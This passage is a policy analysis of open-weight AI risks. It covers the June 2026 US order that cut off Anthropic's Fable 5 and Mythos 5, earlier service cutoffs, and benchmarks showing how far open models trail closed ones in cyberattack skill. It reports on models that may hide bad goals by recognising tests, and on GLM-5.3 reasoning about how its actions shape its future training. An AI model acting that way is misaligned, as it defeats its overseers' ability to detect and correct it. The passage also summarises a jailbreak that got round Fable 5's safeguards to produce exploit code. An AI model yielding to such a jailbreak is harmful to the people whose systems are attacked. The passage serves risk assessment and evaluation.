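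Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. His greatest worry was that an authoritarian government would build the world's most powerful AI, whether or not it published the weights.

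He did think that open weights may carry more risk of cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with bad goals, since developers can hardly monitor them and cannot withdraw them. He doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. He gave the example of a model that could quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending against that weapon would take years even in the best case, as it did in Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

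Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The tests would show whether open models are riskier, so nobody would have to assume it. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against companies that train their models on a rival model's outputs at industrial scale.

Both sides had money at stake. Axios reports that critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business. Nvidia, which led the letter, sells the chips people need to run open models.

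Neither of them wanted a ban, and both accepted that nobody can recall published weights, so they disagreed about less than the headlines suggested. The letter's argument shows that defenders need capable models, but those models need not be public if closed developers serve defenders reliably. That same month, Claude models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an intrusion, which suggests that closed developers are not always reliable.

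Amodei's tests could measure how well a model designs an attack, but not the offence-defence balance, which also depends on how quickly hospitals install patches and how much vaccine a country can make. As he acknowledged, the tests would also have to be global, and so would need China's agreement.

### Models that nobody can recall

A published model could be dangerous even if all its users were honest, because they could lose control of it, meaning that it acts against their intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. Suppose a model acquires bad goals during training but behaves well in tests because it recognises them as tests. The developer publishes the weights, and someone discovers the problem months later. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use.

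A developer can replace a model that runs only as a service, but it can't make everyone who downloaded an open-weight model install a correction. Even finding the affected products may be hard. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often in several countries.

Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety laboratory Apollo Research, describe an early sign of how a bad goal might survive training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, they report that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its present actions might influence its later training. A model with bad goals could use such reasoning to protect them by behaving well during training. In the cases they saw, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals that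 it thought its developer, Z.AI, wanted. But the model's weights are public, so Z.AI could not withdraw it if someone found a worse case.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.3, helped write the framework. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, since the argument concerns capable models with bad goals, and few models so far have been capable enough to test it. But the argument is limited, because recall helps only if the developer discovers the problem before the damage is done. Before then, a closed model with bad goals might do more harm than an open one, because it would probably be running on far more computers.

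*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) points out that builders are less likely to lose control of a model if they can easily change its behaviour, but a criminal who downloads the weights can change its behaviour just as easily. For very capable open models of this kind, the main danger might be large-scale misuse by people.

Supporters of openness can reply that many varied systems are safer than a few identical ones. Kapoor and colleagues point to Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that endangered computers around the world because so many used processors with similar designs. They expect open models to produce more varied products, because users can customise them more freely.

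Suppose each model has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden bad goal. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 10 per cent chance that every system has the problem. If people use five models whose faults are independent, the chance that all five are bad falls to 0.001 per cent, but the chance that at least one is bad rises to 41 per cent. Using several models is therefore safer if the sound systems can contain the bad ones, but more dangerous if one bad system can cause a catastrophe by itself.

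The calculation also depends on the faults being independent. A thousand customised versions of one open model may all inherit the same fault, so publishing weights increases variety only if people build on several models.

### A cost that falls on outsiders

The insurance formula counts only what the holder of a fallback gains and pays. A disaster would mostly hurt other people, who have no say in the release and may get nothing from it. Their expected cost per year is:

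expected cost = marginal risk × size of the disaster

Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.10 to 0.13 per cent. The marginal risk is 0.03 percentage points, so the expected cost is $300 million a year. In most years no disaster happens, so the release appears to cost nothing. The expected cost recurs every year until defences improve, because nobody can reverse the release.

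| Marginal risk per year | $100 billion disaster | $1 trillion disaster | $10 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 points | $3 million | $30 million | $300 million |
| 0.03 points | $30 million | $300 million | $3 billion |
| 0.3 points | $300 million | $3 billion | $30 billion |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody can yet measure the chance of a rare disaster to a hundredth of a percentage point. The release could even make a disaster less likely. If it helped defenders enough to lower the chance from 0.10 to 0.09 per cent, outsiders would gain $100 million a year.

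Even a tiny probability of a very large disaster has a high expected cost. Bostrom counts the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade as the devastation of civilisation. The world produces more than $100 trillion a year, so that would cost at least $500 trillion. A release that raised the yearly chance of such a disaster by one in a million would then have an expected cost of at least $500 million a year. Hanson's warning applies here, because a critic could use such a figure to condemn almost any technology, and no experiment could show that the chance was really one in a billion. A case for restricting a release is stronger if it identifies who would misuse the model, what they lack now and how the model would supply it.

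As with risks, only the benefits that a release adds should count. If older open-weight models already provide a good fallback, the benefit is only the improvement over them. But suppose the government in the earlier example could get its fallback only from this release, and gained $80 million a year from it. Four such governments would together gain more than the release's total expected cost of $300 million.

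No single government has a reason to do that calculation. If its country would suffer 1 per cent of the damage from a disaster, its share of the expected cost is $3 million a year. It would favour the release even if nobody else gained and the world lost $220 million a year. Developers have a similar incentive because they bear only part of the potential cost of the risks their models create, as Bengio and colleagues note.

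## Cutoffs that have happened, and what they cost

A government deciding whether a fallback is worth paying for needs to know how often cutoffs happen and how much users lose. So far, only one order by a supplier's home government has cut off customers around the world from a leading AI model. The United States issued it in June 2026, and it lasted less than three weeks. A few earlier disputes were narrower, or involved email and office software instead of AI.

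### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for cyber defenders.

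At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-American staff. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans, whom the order did not mention.

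Anthropic's other models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, the latest of its less powerful models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Allied governments kept access to Mythos Preview, the April version, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

Some companies may not have known they were affected. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that some business software adopts the newest model automatically. A company could therefore have been sending its sales or coding work to Fable 5 without choosing to. Greenberg Traurig also warns that changing models takes more than redirecting requests, because a company may have promised its customers to handle data in a particular way, or may have to validate a new model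 before using it.

### Conflicting accounts of the reason

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials gave Anthropic a more specific reason, that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards.

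Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If those tests are right, this jailbreak added almost no risk. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the tests could not rule out a worse jailbreak. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that someone would likely find a method that eventually defeats the safeguards across the board.

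Administration officials told Axios that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body. Anthropic says that researchers there judged both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler and Anthropic could both be right if officials thought the underlying model was too dangerous even with strong safeguards.

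Other claims rest on unnamed sources. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions, as unconfirmed, reports that officials feared a China-linked group would reach Mythos through the jailbreak.

The order also came during a dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Kahn quotes observers who saw the June order as further punishment, and others who thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. The public evidence does not settle which motive mattered most. But none of these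 explanations concerns anything ordinary foreign customers did, so a hospital in Lyon could have kept to every term of its contract and still lost the model that evening.

### A fast order on uncertain legal ground

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the department relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence in certain countries.

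Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted that either power extended that far. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the order covered all foreigners. The department's advice from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export was still on its website. The letter did not say which controlled products people would need the models to develop or use, although the legal definition of "technology" depends on that. The department might have had a stronger legal case if it had restricted particular outputs, but as the Harvard Law Review observes, the letter targeted the models themselves.

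The weakness of the legal case made little difference to customers. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic complied the same day and argued afterwards. Kessler testified that a letter of this type needs no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. On 18 June, when the models had been off for six days, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick with questions about what they called a "significant new application" of export controls. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

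### How access came back

The government restored access in stages, starting with American organisations:

- On 26 June a second letter exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The organisations were American ones that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed off.
- On 30 June a third letter said that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
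- On 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to wait until Anthropic could reconnect them.

The controls lasted 18 days, and most Fable 5 users lost access for 19 days. Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over their access.

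In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised officials earlier access to new models and computing power for testing them. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the department can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

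The model was slightly less useful when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8.

The US government can also limit access without issuing an order. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that such decisions will grow into a system in which allies get weaker, delayed or revocable versions of American models, much as they do with some American weapons. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily.

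### Thin evidence of losses

The clearest claim of harm comes from Legion, an American start-up that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, which sued the government on 23 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes the filing, in which Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and said it had lost the tool at the centre of its development. The article gives no figure for the loss. Legion had reason to use strong language, because American courts generally expect a company seeking an urgent injunction to show irreparable harm. Legion had been able to use Fable 5 for three days, and Opus 4.8 was still available.

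Security specialists had a better case, because Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Defense One (2026) reported an official's statement that red teams at the US National Security Agency, who attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing. The order was meant to keep the model from foreign intelligence services, but it also cut off these American teams. According to IBTimes UK, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for dangers, lost access as well. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration in the cybersecurity and technology industries. None of these accounts identifies an attack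 that succeeded, or a flaw that went unfixed, because a defender lacked the model.

Some reports made claims their evidence did not support. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reported that the order shut down government and private projects worldwide, but named none. It quoted Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, who said that British hospitals had been piloting the model, though any pilot of Fable 5 was at most three days old.

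The timing of the order probably explains much of the shortage of evidence. The research company Forrester judged the direct losses limited because businesses had not had time to build Fable 5 into their work. If the order had come a year after release, with thousands of products depending on the model, it could have cost far more. L in the insurance formula was small in June because users lost only the difference between a very new model and the next best one.

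### Whether users switched to open weights

The best figures on switching come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can reach hundreds of models from different companies with one account. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, used its data to work out each developer's share of the text that users sent in:

| Week | Anthropic | Z.AI | DeepSeek | Google | OpenAI |
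|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 10.5% | 3.4% |
| 9–15 June | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 4.5% |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points after the week of the order, while Z.AI's rose from zero to 6.7 per cent. The article concludes that users moved from Anthropic to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI announced on 16 June.

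Its own daily figures point to a different cause. If the cutoff had driven people to Z.AI, some of them should have started using its older model, GLM-5.1, from 13 to 15 June, when Fable 5 was already gone and GLM-5.2 had not yet appeared. But developers sent GLM-5.1 between 36 and 50 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, less than the usual 63 billion. Two of those days fell on a weekend, but traffic was also below usual on the Monday. It jumped to 231 billion tokens on 16 June, the day GLM-5.2 was announced.

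The "nothing" in the table is also misleading. At 63 billion tokens a day, GLM-5.1 alone would have had nearly 2 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in the first week, so the Z.AI column seems to count only the new model. The article also gives conflicting dates for the launch of GLM-5.2, placing it one day after the order in one passage and on 16 June in others.

Anthropic's decline looks smaller when measured from the week before Fable 5 came out. Its share was 1.5 points lower at the end of June than in that week, but OpenRouter's total traffic had grown by a third, so developers were sending Anthropic over a fifth more text. DeepSeek lost 6.8 points in the same period and Google lost 3.2, though no government had cut off either. Price was already drawing developers to Chinese open-weight models. GLM-5.2, for example, cost a tenth as much per token as Fable 5. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing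 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) puts Chinese open-weight models at more than half of OpenRouter's usage by June, up from about 2 per cent in mid-2025, with rapid growth since March.

Even a clear shift on OpenRouter would be weak evidence about fallbacks in the strict sense. Its customers are developers who can change models in minutes, unlike a hospital or a ministry. Most of them also use open-weight models on someone else's computers. They can move to another host if one fails, because several companies can run the same weights, but they don't hold a copy themselves. Organisations that run their own copies don't appear in the data.

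There is some evidence that companies at least made plans. According to Tom's Hardware, the security executive Alex Stamos said American companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models. Fortune (2026) found many more businesses talking about open models, and argued that potential customers had learned from the order to keep a fallback. Neither report gives the number of contracts or shows that anyone moved important work.

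### How allied governments responded

Foreign politicians mostly saw the order as a warning about dependence. Two days after it, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this". He wanted Canada to build and diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that President Macron promoted a joint French and Indian effort, Carns wanted Britain to develop its own leading models, and the Dutch member of the European Parliament Bart Groothuis said that Europe needed its own language models and open-weight models or would face "digital colonization".

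A Stanford FSI memo, drawing on a workshop held five days after the order, explains what was missing from this debate. The incident had shown that a model might have dangerous abilities, but people abroad were mainly alarmed that Washington had a "kill switch". Many middle powers and emerging economies see AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats as remote, and worry more about dependence and the market power of a few companies. The memo reports experts' views, not a survey of governments, but if it is right, many governments will ignore even their own country's share of the risk from open weights.

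The memo also predicts that countries will look for ways to deter a cutoff, such as control over critical minerals or cheap energy for data centres. It warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because the other side will then find another supplier.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that the order will push countries towards national models and open weights. It mentions the European Commission's new package on technological sovereignty and a plan by BAE Systems, Thales UK and other firms for a "fully sovereign" British model. Another of its examples, the Latin American project Latam-GPT, was announced in February, before the order, so it can't be an effect of it. France may have gone furthest. According to Tom's Hardware, France cited the cutoff when it decided to replace Palantir, an American data-analysis company,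 with a domestic supplier.

Governments also tried to regain access. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in Evian during the cutoff, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the order and the meeting was inconclusive. The day after the controls ended, a European Commission spokesman told Axios that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos. In the meantime the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is also American. The United Arab Emirates asked that trusted partners help design the controls. The week before, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains.

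A customer would behave roughly this way if it wanted a fallback for routine work but knew that none matched Mythos. This behavior also suggests that the United States lost some trust because of the order but has not yet lost many customers.

### Earlier cutoffs

In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. China had never been on its list of supported countries, so the company was enforcing an existing rule against people who had found ways around it. The developers had about two weeks to switch to another provider. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.AI) offered to help them switch, and Microsoft said its cloud customers in China could still use OpenAI's models. Chinese developers could also download capable open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen.

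In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries, wherever they operate. It argued that such companies might have to share data with their governments or help their intelligence services. The Financial Times quoted an Anthropic executive who expected the change to cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is the only public cost estimate in any of these cases, and it covers only the supplier's loss. The customers' loss could be smaller or larger, depending on whether they found a good substitute.

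Two other disputes in 2025 involved Microsoft services rather than AI models. The United States had imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both statements can be true, since Microsoft was referring to the court and the report concerned Khan's account, but it remains unclear who decided to disconnect him. Two weeks before the report, according to RUSI, Microsoft had promised as part of a set of commitments to Europe that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend services there. The International Criminal Court later chose to replace Microsoft's office software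 with a German open-source package.

Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner about 49 per cent owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The European Union imposed sanctions on it in July 2025, and a few days later Microsoft cut off its email and other services. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, saying that it had received no warning, that it had lost access to its own data, and that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to act. Microsoft restored the services within about eight days of cutting them off. Trusting the American government would not have protected Nayara, because an American company had applied European sanctions to an Indian customer.

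| Case | Who decided | Notice | Length | Would locally held weights have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and China, 2024 | OpenAI | About two weeks | Open-ended | Yes |
| Anthropic and Chinese-owned firms, 2025 | Anthropic | None | Open-ended | Yes, for firms able to run them |
| International Criminal Court, 2025 | Disputed, after US sanctions | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | About eight days | No |
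| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US government, and Anthropic for American users | About 90 minutes | 14 to 19 days for most users | Partly |

Open weights would have helped most in the two Chinese cases, where the restriction had no end date and users needed a general-purpose model. In June 2026, an open-weight model could have taken over routine work, but Opus 4.8 could have done the same with much less trouble. An open-weight model could not have replaced Mythos 5 for the specialists who lost the most.

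The two Microsoft cases call for a different kind of preparation. A refinery that cannot open its own files gains nothing from a language model on a local disk, and it might not be able to run one if it rents its computers from the same supplier. A government that wants to keep working through a cutoff needs local copies of its data and a second way to send email, whatever it decides about AI.

### Estimating the next cutoff

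These cases show that suppliers and governments do cut off access, sometimes within hours, and that allies and paying customers are not exempt. They are a poor basis for estimating p, the yearly chance of a cutoff. In the four years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the home government of a leading developer once ordered it to withdraw a released model from foreign customers. If such orders arrive at a steady average rate, one event in four years gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 75 per cent for the yearly chance. Over that range, V in the earlier example of a government with a $40 million fallback goes from a loss of about $36 million a year to a gain of about $410 million.

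The rate is probably not steady either. The US government now knows that the method works, and it will have more reasons to use it as models become more capable. But officials may have fewer reasons to issue emergency orders if companies show them models before release.

The number of events also depends on what counts as a cutoff. In 2023 an order from Italy's data-protection authority led OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Including it would double the number, although a country worried about foreign pressure has little reason to insure against its own regulator. Suspensions of single accounts rarely become public, and when a threat to cut off access succeeds, there is no cutoff to record.

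We can learn even less from the June order about a long, hostile cutoff. The developer spent the whole period negotiating to get its customers back. The government had no dispute with most of the countries affected, and it left every other American model available. A government trying to force a concession from another country would choose a moment when the loss hurt, keep the restriction in place until that country gave way, and include the models that users would otherwise switch to, perhaps along with the cloud services that host them. Opus 4.8 would then be unavailable too, and the target country would have to rely on whatever models it could run without American help.

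## How far downloadable models trail the best closed ones

A country left with only the models it can run itself would be using AI some months behind the best closed models. In late 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by about three months on a general index of ability. On tests of cyberattack skills, most estimates of the lag fall between four and seven months. People who rely on open models as a fallback want the lag to be short, but defenders want more time to prepare before anyone can download a model that matches today's closed ones.

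### Turning test scores into months

To measure the lag, researchers give open and closed models the same test, choose a score and compare when each kind of model first reached it. For example, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months after that model came out, according to *How far behind are open models?* According to the same analysis, this method makes the lag look longer than it is. The first model to pass a score has often had some luck, and closed models get more chances to be lucky because testers usually run more of them.

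The lag also depends on the day it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, so it is smallest when measured on release day.

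| Open-weight model | Lag on the day its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, July 2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, November 2026) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, December 2026) | 175 days |

These figures show no steady trend. Ergo was the best American open-weight model, so a government that refused to use Chinese weights would have had a fallback almost six months behind. Raschka compared only models the public could use. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the lag behind those would be longer.

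### Why the estimates disagree

In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the average lag on its general index at three months. It found an average lag of four months for early 2026. The lag can disappear on a different index. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index at its launch. Raschka avoided that index because its tests change between versions.

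The gap depends more on the type of task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, against OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3 per cent on a test of general knowledge, almost level with GPT-5's 89.8, but 40.0 per cent on a set of hacking exercises, where GPT-5 scored 73.5.

The Decoder suggests that such gaps may come from distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about cyberattacks, so a rival who collected Claude's answers would get few on that subject. Developers can also hold a skill back on purpose. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attack code and reduced it before releasing the weights. Part of a measured lag may therefore be deliberate, and another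 developer could choose not to hold the skill back.

Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking, partly because a test no longer separates models once most of them score near the top. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, therefore divides the history of language models into three eras and uses different tests for each. The researchers found that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. Three eras allow only two comparisons, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of models was subjective. Their result is also compatible with a constant lag behind the leader, because the best closed models have improved by the time an open model matches the first closed model of an era.

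### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

The most detailed public measurement of this gap is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. It tested open and closed models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, and gave each model five attempts at each task. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed an expert with at least ten years of experience.

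The best open-weight model in the study, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, performed about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

The second test was a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. This one, "The Last Ones", had about 20 machines, and an attacker had to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models even when new.

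AISI bases its headline lag of four to seven months on GLM-5.2's results on the two tests. Its earlier estimate, six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, came from internal tests, so outsiders cannot easily check how much the lag has narrowed. AISI treats the cyber range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used only a few ranges. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

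The open models were cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model the same amount of text to work with rather than the same budget. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times. Repeated attempts don't help if a model always gets stuck at the same step, but they help a lot if success is partly luck. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. On a real network, however, the failed attempts might alert somebody. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

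AISI thinks its results slightly understate what the open models could do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Better instructions or software tools might have helped. People who hold the weights can also keep improving a model long after testing ends.

### Kimi K3 and the choice of yardstick

Later that month, CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. The model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

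Those results give at least two estimates of the lag. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16 steps in earlier British tests, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind on average progress. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack in April, succeeding in three of ten attempts, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported. GPT-5.5 soon succeeded in two of ten. Measured by the first complete attack, Kimi K3 was less than four months behind.

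A test of writing attack code could not show how long the lag was, because Kimi K3 had not yet caught up with the leading American models. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and measures how far it gets towards exploiting each one. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). They reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it for none.

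The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities. Ordinary customers cannot do that, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For someone without special access, the gap between what the two kinds of model would do was therefore smaller than the gap in scores. CAISI also called the assessment preliminary and based its overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

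By the autumn, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model on cyber tests. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an open model but still behind the leaders (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared it with closed models on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

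Much of the difference between Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months and AISI's shorter one comes from the date of measurement. Epoch AI counted back from October, although Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing GLM-5.3 on 21 August. Counting from the model's release would shorten the lag by about two months, to four to five months.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

In December AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, one of the two models that the June 2026 order had taken offline. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new ranges with stronger defences than "The Last Ones". Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the detailed results:

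- The first range was a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, and the model started inside it. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in two.
- On a harder version the model started outside the network, with no passwords and only a vulnerable website to attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 got no further than step 21, but the two did about equally well on average.
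- The hardest range had no known way in. Both models failed in all 12 of their attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke in every time they completed a run.

Samples this small cannot show which model is better, because three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The results do support AISI's conclusion that the two are comparable. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per break-in on the first network, which is less than a day's pay for a security specialist in most rich countries.

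Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out, and published its weights 148 days (nearly five months) after Mythos 5's release. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. The lag could be longer, because Mythos 5 may not have been the first closed model to reach this level. If Mythos Preview could have done as well in April, the lag was six to seven months.

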